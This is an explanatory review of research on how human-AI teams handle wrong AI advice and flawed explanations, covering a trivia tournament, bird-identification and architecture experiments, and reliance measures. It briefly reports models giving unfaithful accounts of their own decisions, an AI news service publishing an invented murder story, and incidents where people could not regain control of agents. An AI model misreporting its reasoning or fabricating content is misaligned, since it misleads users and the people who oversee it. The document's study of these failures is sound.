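# How Teams Respond to Flawed AI Explanations and Recover from AI Errors

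## What counts as an AI error, a flawed explanation and a recovery?

A human–AI team is two or more people who work with at least one AI to give a single answer or finish a single task. The AI gives advice, meaning an answer, a prediction or a recommendation, and often an explanation, meaning the reasons, evidence or highlighted features it presents in support. Either can be wrong. Research on how teams respond comes from human–computer interaction, the psychology of group decisions and safety studies of operating crews. Much of this research also uses "team" for one person with one AI, but findings about such pairs apply only partly to larger teams because one person has no other person to argue with.

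*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which teams of up to three experienced players each worked with two AIs. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players conferred and settled on nitrogen before seeing any AI output. They then saw that one AI, which they knew as RodeRunner, had answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other, Magicarp, had answered nitrogen with 87%. Nitrogen was correct, because boron is element 5, fluorine is element 9 and the midpoint is 7. RodeRunner's explanation had set the problem up properly but got the arithmetic wrong. The team kept nitrogen and won the ten points.

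The team did well, but it is hard to say how well, because Magicarp supported the right answer and nobody knows whether the players would have resisted RodeRunner's advice without that support. The organisers did record the answer the team gave before seeing any advice. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the AIs had changed the team's answer.

### Wrong advice

AI advice is wrong when it doesn't match the right answer, which assumes that there is one. A chemistry question has a right answer, but personal and moral questions may not, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied reliance on AI in tasks with a fixed answer and a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the advice.

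A well-calibrated AI can still make confident errors. If it states 93% confidence, it should be wrong about 7 times in 100, and carbon could have been one of those seven. But across the tournament, Gor and colleagues found that when people and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance. This result comes from an earlier generation of models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

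Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot. If every error were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it does better than the people on average, and never follow it if it does worse. Judging advice case by case helps only when there is some sign that the advice is wrong.

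### Wrong explanations

An AI can give right advice with a wrong explanation, or wrong advice with a right explanation. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to such mismatches in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI is explainable AI). They asked 136 people to identify birds with the help of an AI that named a species and gave a reason. Each person saw twelve birds, three for each combination of right or wrong advice with a right or wrong explanation.

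| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | The AI says Magnolia Warbler and describes a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head. All of it fits. | The AI says Cerulean Warbler and mentions a grey head, which that species does not have. |
| **Wrong advice** | The AI says Bewick's Wren and describes one accurately, but the bird is something else. | The AI says Yellow-billed Cuckoo and describes a white bird with a black wing. The bird is not that cuckoo, and that cuckoo does not look like this. |

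Morrison and colleagues count an explanation as right when it fits the species the AI named, so a "right explanation" for wrong advice accurately describes the wrong bird. In one case, the AI labelled a Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler and showed the three most similar images it had, all of Tennessee Warblers. This counts as a wrong explanation because the pictures do not fit the label, although they were also the best available clue that the label was wrong for anyone who could recognise the birds.

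When advice and its explanation differ in quality, the harm depends on the combination. People may reject right advice because its explanation is poor, or accept wrong advice because its explanation is persuasive. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, considers the second case perhaps the worse one. People can also miss a bad explanation when the advice is right, since they tend to look less hard at the reasoning when they agree with the conclusion. This can still do harm, because wrong explanations can leave a person less able to do the task alone afterwards, according to work that *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews.

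RodeRunner's explanation used the right method but got the sum wrong. Morrison and colleagues classify written explanations as either right or wrong, and they count one as wrong if any part of it doesn't fit the named species. They put the Cerulean Warbler's description in the "wrong" column only because of the grey head. By that standard RodeRunner's explanation is wrong, although anyone who redid the sum would have arrived at nitrogen.

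"Wrong" also covers several faults. A false explanation states something untrue, like the warbler's grey head. An incomplete explanation may contain nothing untrue but leave out the factors that determined the decision. Designers often simplify a complex model to make it readable, and this can remove those factors. Padding an explanation with irrelevant factors can also obscure the ones that mattered. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of an explanation that cites every available feature although most had no influence on the decision.

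An unfaithful explanation misreports how the AI reached its advice, even if everything it says about the case is true. Language models are prone to this because they generate explanations by the same process as their answers and have no access to information about how they made a prediction (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The explanation may or may not match how the model reached its answer.

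Researchers can test for this by altering the case and checking whether the next decision agrees with the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model's account of a choice about pedestrians implied that it would not swerve, but it did when researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading account on the same question. Overall, the explanations of every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, though even the best performers' explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* is more sceptical about such tests, partly because a model can answer an identical question differently on different runs, which makes any single mismatch hard to interpret.

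How a team can catch a flaw in an explanation depends on the type of flaw. Anyone who knows the bird can catch a false statement, but noticing an omission takes someone who knows the missing fact. Even a long discussion of a single case is unlikely to expose an unfaithful explanation, because nothing the team can see is wrong. To find the flaw, someone has to change the case and ask the AI again.

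### Recovery

Recovery means noticing an AI error, finding out what is wrong, correcting the result and adjusting later use of the AI. In another example from the trivia tournament, a team managed only some of these steps. In one phase of the game, the AIs could buzz in and answer for their team. A question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, presumably because of the hat. The answer was Christ. Everyone saw the error at once, but the team couldn't correct it because a wrong answer barred them from that question. Within moments, and without needing to work out why the AI was wrong, the players adjusted their use of it by asking the organisers to mute it for the rest of the game.

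The steps need not come in order. Plant operators sometimes fix a fault before looking for its cause, or repeat diagnosis and correction. In *A systems perspective of managing error recovery and tactical re-planning*, a paper on operating teams in safety-critical work, Kontogiannis complained that researchers had concentrated almost entirely on detection and knew little about what came after.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an experiment on AI agents with no human participants, shows why detecting an error is not enough to recover from it. It gave agents that operate computers a task that had already gone wrong. Some got no hint, some were told there was an error, and some were told which step was at fault. Telling agents there was an error led to 15 more recoveries, 13 of them in cases where the agent had misread a detail. Identifying the step led to another 23, 19 of them from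 planning errors. No agent recovered from a planning error unaided, since a bad plan produces nothing on the screen that looks wrong. Agents recovered from only 2 of the 86 failures that the paper classes as termination errors, even when they knew the faulty step. People may do better than these agents, but they too must work out what to do after hearing that something is wrong.

In a team, different members may handle different steps of recovery. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) observes that whoever detects an error may be neither the one who caused it nor the one who can fix it. Detection therefore achieves little until somebody reports the error. In the experiments reported in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human caught errors but rarely fixed them. *Collective Failure*, a chapter on errors in teams, distinguishes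 errors that start with one member from errors that start with the whole team at once, because the two spread differently. If everybody has read the same wrong advice, members tend to make mistakes together. These correlated errors are a problem because they leave nobody in a good position to object.

People can also notice an error too late, or notice it in time but fail to change the outcome. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving AI agents, has a category for cases where people recognised a problem and tried to stop the agent or take over but did not regain control. It also records that NewsBreak's AI published an invented story about a Christmas Day murder, which the local police then had to debunk publicly.

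### Adviser, team member, facilitator

The form an error takes depends on the AI's job. The tournament gave the same AIs two jobs. As advisers, they suggested answers and the players decided. At the buzzer, they were team members who acted on their own, and a mistake lost points before anyone could object. An AI can also be a facilitator, which guides a group's discussion by, for instance, summarising the debate, asking for clarification or pointing out that two goals conflict. A facilitator doesn't supply the answer, so it can't give wrong advice in the usual sense, but it could leave one member's objection out of a summary, and the others might never notice. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) describes AI in all of these jobs, and also as a devil's advocate that argues against a recommendation or a majority view.

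Researchers use the term "human-AI team" for very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers on such teams into five types. In one study, a person and a face-recognition system decided who could enter a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI carried out aerial reconnaissance photography. Hughes and Habli question whether findings transfer between such different set-ups. The person at the door can look at the face and overrule the match, whereas the people in the photography study have to coordinate a flight with an AI that has its own tasks.

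### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Asking people how much they trust the AI is a weak substitute for watching what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far they followed the AI's advice.

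Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of behaviour, both of which need an initial answer:

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the team switches to the AI's advice when the team's initial answer was wrong and the advice was right.

*Relative self-reliance* = cases in which the team keeps its right answer ÷ all cases with a right initial answer and wrong advice.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and someone who always judged advice correctly would score 1 on each. Both measures are needed because a design change can affect them differently. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people, working alone, tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance stayed roughly the same (71.9% without highlights, 69.5% with them).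 *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations showing similar examples made people more willing to accept correct advice than highlighted features did, but people also gave up more of their own correct answers.

Suppose the AI is wrong 20 times on a task with two options. In 10 of these cases, the team's initial answer is right, but in 4 of those the team switches to the AI's wrong answer. In the other 10, the team's initial answer is wrong and stays wrong. Because there are only two options, the team's initial answer in those 10 cases is the same as the AI's.

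| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Harmful switching (right answer abandoned for wrong advice) | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 10 | 60% |

A paper could correctly report this team's "over-reliance" as either 70%, which is how often the team ends up wrong alongside the AI, or 40%, which is how often it gives up a right answer because of the AI's advice. Another formula, which Raees and Papangelis list, divides the harmful switches by all cases of initial disagreement, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI also gave right advice 30 times when the team had started out wrong, over-reliance would be 4 of 40, or 10%, even though the team's behavior had not changed.

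Agreement with wrong advice also depends on how accurate the team was before it saw the AI's advice. If a stronger team starts right in 15 of the 20 cases and abandons 6 of those correct answers, its harmful switching is still 40%, but it now agrees with wrong advice in 11 of 20 cases, or 55%. It looks more resistant to the AI only because it is better at the task. This can distort comparisons between groups and individuals, because the two may not start from the same level.

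The switching measures also miss some errors and recoveries, because they leave out every case in which the initial answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can tell in such cases whether people relied on the AI or already held the same view. In the example, this removes 10 of the 20 cases. The AI may have reinforced the team's mistake in some of them, which the measures would not detect. They would also miss a team that corrected, through discussion, an error it shared with the AI. Schemmer and colleagues reasonably regard such a correction as collaboration rather than reliance, but it is one of the more interesting outcomes for a study of teams. In the trivia tournament, teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of the cases in which neither they nor the AIs had it at first.

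Many studies show the AI's advice together with the task and record no initial answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) defend this design in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, arguing that much real work happens this way and that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. However, the design lets researchers measure only how often people follow or override the AI, not how often they switch answers after seeing its advice. Accuracy can't substitute for that measure, because teams that use the advice differently can get the same score. If the AI is right 7 times in 10, a team that always follows it scores 7, and so does a team that overrides all 3 errors and 3 of the right answers.

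Comparing how often people reject wrong AI advice can easily mislead when the rates cover different cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants without explanations overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of all trials that contained it, including those they would have got wrong unaided. In the hotel-review experiment, people without explanations resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time, but this rate covers only cases in which they had the right answer to start with. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they were better judges.

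Studies also label the same behavior differently. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged reliance by the final answer alone, ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme based on whether the technology dominates its users. If a person starts with a wrong answer and then adopts correct advice, this counts as "appropriate reliance" by the final-answer standard but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance scheme. To compare two studies, a reader needs the counts behind the percentages: how often the initial answer was right, how often the advice was right, and what people finally chose in each case.

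## What does a flawed explanation do to one person?

Team members have usually each read an AI's advice and formed a view before they discuss it. Most experiments on flawed explanations study only this first step, with one person and one AI. A wrong explanation can make people less likely to follow good advice. But in one experiment, wrong explanations also seemed to protect experts from bad advice, while accurate explanations misled them.

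### Identifying birds

Morrison and colleagues studied bird identification by pairing right and wrong advice with right and wrong explanations. They took the wrong explanations from the output of an existing image model, using a field guide to find those that did not fit the species the model had named. This gave them wrong explanations for right advice without changing the advice, and the errors were ones that a real system had made.

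Participants named each bird themselves, looked at the AI's answer and explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about exactly half the birds. For some participants, the explanation was a one-line description of colours and markings. The others saw the three photographs that the model rated most similar to the bird. A set of photographs counted as wrong if at least two showed a species other than the one the AI had named. For one Nashville Warbler, which the AI identified correctly, the photographs showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

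A short test split the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Without help, the experts identified nearly half the birds and the non-experts fewer than one in ten.

The photographs had the clearer effects. When non-experts started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 26 percentage points less often if the photographs did not match the advice. Experts switched 16 points less often, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.10). Their caution makes sense, because photographs of three other birds are poor evidence for the AI's answer.

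Wrong advice misled experts more often when it came with accurate photographs. Experts who had named the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs were inaccurate, but only 29% of the time if they were accurate. The "accurate" photographs were three consistent pictures of the wrong species, and Morrison and colleagues think the consistency made the advice look certain. One participant wanted the AI to sound assertive "when all of the reference pictures match up".

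Another, simpler reason for the apparent benefit of wrong explanations may be how the researchers defined "wrong". When both the advice and the photographs were wrong, the photographs failed to match the bird on screen in only 40% of cases. In the rest, they seem to have shown the bird the participant was trying to name, like the Tennessee Warblers mentioned earlier. An expert who saw those photographs had good evidence for keeping the right answer.

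Errors in the written descriptions mattered less. They changed how often non-experts switched to correct advice by 3 points and how often experts kept their own correct answers by 9, and either difference could be due to chance. Many descriptions were generic enough to fit several species, so there was little difference between right and wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues warn against ranking the two formats because the photographs and descriptions gave people different information. The AI's tone also made no measurable difference, as people relied on it about equally whether it wrote "definitely" or "might be".

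With the AI's help, experts identified 55% to 57% of the birds correctly, better than the AI alone or their own unaided score. Non-experts improved to between 43% and 46%, mostly by adopting the AI's answers, which made them vulnerable to errors in its explanations. Non-experts who saw photographs as explanations scored 49% when the photographs were right and 37% when they were wrong.

The study provides very little evidence about whether non-experts stick with a right answer when the AI contradicts it, because they rarely had one. The 28 non-experts who read descriptions made 336 first guesses. About 21 were right, and the AI contradicted only some of those.

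### After the AI is gone

A wrong explanation could also do harm later by teaching people something false. In memory research, the "misinformation effect" is the way misleading information changes what people remember of an event. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) apply the term to AI explanations in *Don't Be Fooled*.

The researchers asked 160 people to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever support their group received, then six more alone. At the end, they described each style in their own words. The AI's advice was always right. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers prompted it to produce wrong ones for one group. The wrong explanations pointed to features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style, so looking at the building would not expose the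 error. Participants could, however, click a button to read a correct summary of all three styles.

| Group (40 people each) | Twelve buildings with support | Six buildings alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with right explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

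While the AI was present, people given wrong explanations did worse than people given right ones (p = 0.021). The advice itself was always correct, so they did worse because they rejected good advice.

The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Spitzer and colleagues write in the abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, but conclude in their results that the data do not support this. The nine-point gap between people given right and wrong explanations on the final six buildings could be due to chance (p = 0.085), and people given wrong explanations did about as well as people given none. In the preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (2024), the researchers had counted the same p-value as support for their hypothesis.

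Much of that gap also existed before anyone saw an explanation. Between the first six buildings and the last six, the group with wrong explanations improved by 11.2 points and the group with right explanations by 13.7. Together with the gap, these gains imply that the group with right explanations started almost seven points ahead.

The descriptions of the styles give somewhat better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations scored lower than people who had received only advice, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046). But they did not score reliably lower than people who had read correct explanations or people who had no AI. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

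It is plausible that people can learn right answers and wrong reasons together, but one fifteen-minute experiment does not establish it. Every explanation the fourth group read was wrong, and people would not keep using a system like that. Longer exposure might entrench the false rules, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest, or it might give people time to notice that the rules are false.

### Persuasion

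A true explanation can still mislead. By 2021, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their score, whether or not they understand its reasons.

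Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases where the AI was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

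On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, the AI alone got 84%, and people who saw the AI's advice and confidence got 89%. Adding explanations to the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

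Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did about 5% better with explanations, perhaps because they could easily see most of its mistakes for themselves.

The researchers also tried showing people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with its uncertain advice, but it did not significantly raise their accuracy.

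These were old models, and most of the explanations were only highlighted words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar pattern with explanations that GPT-4 wrote in paragraphs. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting effort instead of just writing "good job". Each person judged 20 responses under each of five conditions, and the AI was right about 16 of every 20.

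| Condition | Wrong when the AI was wrong (tutors / crowdworkers) | Wrong when the AI was right (tutors / crowdworkers) | Seconds per response (tutors / crowdworkers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Advice only | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Advice and written reasons | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Advice and highlights | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
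| Advice, reasons and highlights | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Without AI, people got more than half of the cases in the first column wrong, so the AI's errors evidently fell on hard cases. The increase over the no-AI row is therefore more informative than the column's raw figures, which Chen and colleagues call over-reliance. Advice alone raised errors on these cases by 14 points among tutors and 22 among crowdworkers. Written reasons raised them further, but reduced errors when the AI was right. Both effects were statistically significant, though the change in overall accuracy was not.

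People probably read the written reasons and found them convincing, whether the advice was right or wrong. They spent four or five seconds longer on each response that included reasons, so inattention is an unlikely cause.

The tutors followed wrong advice less often than the crowdworkers, but they also rejected more correct advice and were less accurate overall. Their training had not made them better at this task. Without AI, they got 70% right and the crowdworkers got 71%. In the bird study, by contrast, the experts could identify more birds. Scepticism towards an AI is useful only when the person can do better than the AI on at least some cases.

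### Can the person check the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose why explanations so often persuade people without helping them. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer, and that checking must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

In their main example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the claim or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, the person can trace the line with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. The AI has already done the slow work of searching, so the person only has to check the result. Even an AI that is less accurate than the person can help, because the person can quickly find and reject its mistakes.

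Most explanations in the research don't work like this. Highlights in a film review show which words influenced the AI, but a reader still has to read the rest to learn whether the reviewer liked the film. A highlight can settle a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, if it marks the sentence in a trusted source that gives the answer. So the format alone doesn't determine whether an explanation is useful.

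It also follows that an explanation need not be faithful. If it lets someone confirm the AI's answer, how the AI reached it doesn't matter for that one decision.

Sometimes checking an explanation can show that the AI's answer is right but not that it is wrong. A valid path proves that a maze has a solution, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Many flawed explanations leave people with the same uncertainty. Someone who knows that Cerulean Warblers have no grey head can reject the AI's description and still not know what the bird is. The AI had identified the bird correctly in that case, but the person may reject its answer because the description was wrong. Even someone who realizes that the answer could still be right has to identify the bird without help.

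To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. Five involved explanations that allowed checking, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Only three of the other 24 did so, and in those three people did as well when given only the AI's advice and confidence. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. They count written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for law-school logic questions. That is defensible, but a fairer test would classify the explanations before running the experiment.

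The tutoring study is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument but is a weak test of it. A paragraph on why some praise is effective gives the reader an opinion to weigh, and even the two senior tutors who labelled the examples sometimes disagreed. Fok and Weld would expect such a paragraph to improve accuracy little or not at all, and Chen and colleagues found no significant gain. Their experiment included no explanation that would have settled the question, so it can't show that such an explanation would have helped.

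Answers are even harder to check when people judge new ideas. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on how people screen early-stage innovations. According to its 2024 conference version, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 global health equity proposals submitted to an MIT Solve competition. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 paper by Lane and colleagues, apparently on the same experiment. Screeners who saw only the AI's recommendations made better decisions than screeners without AI. Those who also saw a written rationale did not, although they followed the AI more often.

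That result goes further than the tutoring study, because the rationale removed a benefit of the advice. If the extra agreement had been spread evenly over good and bad recommendations, decisions should still have improved as long as the recommendations were better than the screeners' own judgement. The rationales may have been most persuasive where the AI was wrong. But this is a second-hand summary, so it should count for less than the tutoring figures until someone repeats the experiment. *Innovating with Generative AI* takes the result as a reason to withhold rationales from screeners altogether, but that would also remove any information that could help a careful screener spot a bad recommendation.

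The hotel-review experiment described earlier partly conflicts with Fok and Weld's argument. Highlighted words don't let anyone confirm that a review is fake, yet they made people more willing to accept correct advice and barely affected how often people resisted wrong advice. An explanation can evidently help somewhat even if people can't use it to check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld could reply that they set a higher standard, requiring the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone.

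They also question whether following wrong advice is always a mistake. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right almost always. If the person cannot tell which cases the AI gets wrong, following it every time is sensible, and the rare resulting error is bad luck. By that standard, many of Chen and colleagues' crowdworkers behaved reasonably, because the AI was right 80% of the time and people were right 71% of the time. These workers would seem gullible if we looked only at the cases where the AI was wrong.

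### With nobody to ask

Every participant in these experiments decided alone. A crowdworker unsure about a piece of praise could not ask a tutor, and a beginner who had never seen a Cerulean Warbler could not ask someone who had. At work, people can often ask a colleague. The makers of WildMe, a tool for identifying wild animals, told Morrison and colleagues that in some organisations junior biologists work with the AI and then send the result to a senior colleague for review. The senior biologist might catch a mistake caused by a bad explanation. But three matching photographs also misled the experts in the bird study, so a reviewer who sees the same explanation may miss the mistake.

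The individual results don't show what a group of experts would do. Suppose three experts have each named a bird correctly, and the AI then shows them wrong advice with three matching photographs. In the bird study, experts in that situation kept their answer 29% of the time. If the three decided independently, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them kept the right answer. But their decisions would not be independent, because they would all see the same photographs. An expert who kept the right answer might also have to persuade two colleagues who had just changed their minds.

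## How do teams judge an AI's explanation together?

A team that reads an AI's explanation has to combine its members' opinions of it into one answer. Members may pool what they know and catch a flaw that each would have missed alone, or they may talk the best-informed person out of a correct answer. Teams did both in the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues held in June 2025. Feng and Boyd-Graber had already used the same game in *What can AI do for me?* (2018) to judge explanations by how much they improved people's play.

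The 2025 tournament had 23 experienced players in nine teams, who played 24 games across one in-person and one online event. Entrants in an open competition had built the 16 AIs, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Each team picked two AIs before a round, with the lowest-scoring team choosing first. Players knew the AIs only by nicknames and could learn how good they were only by watching them play. The question writers targeted the weaknesses of both people and AIs. About 45% of the bonus questions were clearly harder for people, and 11% were clearly harder for the AIs.

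### One question from start to finish

A team that won a quick-fire question earned a three-part bonus question. In the fourth round of the online event, a moderator read out the third part of a bonus question. The players conferred and agreed on an answer, which the organisers recorded without saying whether it was right. The screen then showed answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. One AI, Magicarp, gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while the other, System 1, gave a different answer with 80% confidence.

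The players had reached their answer themselves, and Magicarp, the more confident of the two AIs, agreed with it. But they read the explanations before deciding, and one player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because System 1 had based its explanation on the text of the question and Magicarp had not. The team switched to System 1's answer, which was right.

Other discussions led teams away from the right answer. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, the organisers' summary, describes a question whose answer was Luxembourg City. Some teams had discussed Luxembourg but drifted towards Bonn and Brussels after the AIs suggested them. Gor and colleagues may not have counted this as a team giving up a right answer, because they recorded only the answer the players agreed on. If one player said "Luxembourg" but the others chose something else before they saw the AIs' answers, the team's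 initial answer was recorded as wrong.

### What the AIs added

| Who answers the bonus questions | Right |
|---|---|
| The team, before seeing the AIs | 42.6% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.2% |
| Whichever of its AIs is right, if either is | 77.5% |
| The team or either AI, if any of them is right | 80.5% |
| The team, after seeing the AIs | 81.4% |

The teams nearly doubled their score and did better than someone who could always tell which of the two AIs to believe. The final score can exceed 80.5% because they sometimes found an answer that nobody had proposed.

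Most of the improvement came from taking an AI's answer when the players lacked a confident answer of their own. About half the time they had no answer or were unsure of it, and in 96.3% of those cases they adopted an AI's answer. That was reasonable, since the AI was right in 73.4% of them. These AIs are now dated. *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, from TRAILS, a US institute for trustworthy AI, reports that quiz systems now beat even highly skilled players on many measures of accuracy. A team with stronger AIs would presumably gain more by following them and less by arguing.

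To learn why teams changed their answers, one researcher watched the recordings and noted what players mentioned. Teams followed two AIs that agreed in 54.8% of revised answers and drew on their own knowledge in 35.0%. They cited an explanation in only 4.4% and a confidence score in 2.2%.

Those percentages cover only cases in which at least one of the available answers was right. In a May 2026 version of the paper, Gor and colleagues give enough detail to work out rough counts for the 307 revisions that agreement between the AIs did not settle. Players used their own knowledge in about 230 and were right in 91% of those. An explanation decided about 30, of which 25 were right. Players seem to have recognised many right answers once an AI had suggested them, which is easier than recalling them unaided. An explanation may have helped players recognise an answer even when nobody mentioned it,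 but the recordings can't show how often this happened.

Confidence scores decided only about eleven answers, and six of those were right, so the finding that confidence was no better than chance for choosing between answers is based on very few decisions. The finding is still plausible, because different people built the AIs and each AI had its own way of producing a score. An answer that one AI scored at 95% was not necessarily more likely to be right than one that another AI scored at 80%.

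### How often the AIs misled a team

Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer 1.5% of the time and failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.7% of the time. According to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, a university news article, the researchers had expected players to rely too much on the AIs and were surprised by how often skilled players rightly trusted their own knowledge instead.

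Both error rates are low partly because of the denominator the researchers used. A chart in the paper's appendix breaks the errors down by who agreed with whom. Its percentages are a hundred times too large, but the underlying counts are easy to work out.

| Who gave the same answer | Team gave up a right answer | Team kept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The team and both AIs | 0 of 398 | 1 of 5 |
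| The team and one AI | 3 of 184 | 18 of 25 |
| The two AIs, against the team | 0 of 7 | 2 of 200 |
| Nobody | 6 of 52 | 15 of 284 |
| Total | 9 of 641 (1.4%) | 36 of 514 (7.0%) |

In 398 of the 641 cases where the team started with the right answer, both AIs gave that same answer. These cases don't show whether players would have resisted a wrong answer, and the researchers' own formula for over-reliance should have excluded them because it requires at least one AI to be wrong. Without them, teams gave up a right answer in 9 of 243 cases, or 3.7%. When neither AI supported the team's answer, teams gave it up in 6 of 59 cases, or about 10%. Gor and colleagues attribute a rate above 10% to cases where both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but there were only seven of those, and no team gave up its right answer in any of them.

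The other headline rate, 3.7% for missed opportunities, has a similar problem. The chart shows 36 missed opportunities out of 514, or 7.0%, while a rate of 3.7% would need a base of about 970. The larger base probably includes the many times when the players had no answer. A team with no answer has no wrong answer to keep, so including those cases makes teams look more open to advice than they were. In the May version, teams that were confident of a wrong answer kept it 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure.

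Even this measure misses some failures, because it records only whether the team changed its answer. A team that switched from one wrong answer to another, when the second AI had the right one, counts as making no error. The numbers of decisions used to calculate the rates in the May version also add up to 1,664, although the researchers report 1,440 in total. The rates are best read as approximate.

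By any of these counts, the players held on to right answers far better than the bird experts did. One likely reason is that trivia players usually know when they know something. In the May version, they were confident in 632 of the 666 cases where they started out right. A birdwatcher who has narrowed a small brown bird down to two species has less basis for sticking with the right one when an AI suggests the other.

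### When an AI shares the team's mistake

Teams did worst when one AI repeated their mistake and the other had the right answer. The share of teams that kept the wrong answer in this situation is 60.7% in Gor and colleagues' abstract, 57.6% in their introduction, 72% (18 of 25) based on the counts in their chart, and 64.5% (of 31 cases) in the May version. Whichever is correct, the figure is based on a few dozen cases at most. But the effect is large, since teams in all other situations kept a wrong answer only 2.0% of the time in the May version.

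Some of that gap reflects how sure the players already were. They were confident in 21 of the 31 cases where an AI shared their mistake, but in only 157 of the other 967. The difference is still large among confident teams, who kept 17 of 21 wrong answers when an AI agreed with them and 13 of 157 when neither AI did.

Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it isn't clear that the teams reasoned badly. The chart includes 209 cases where exactly one AI agreed with the team and a right answer was available. The team's answer was already right in 184 of them, or 88%, so a team should usually keep its answer when one AI agrees with it. If the teams had always done so, they would have got 184 right. They kept 181 of those right answers and changed 7 of the 25 wrong ones, which would give them 188 right answers if all seven changes were to the right answer.

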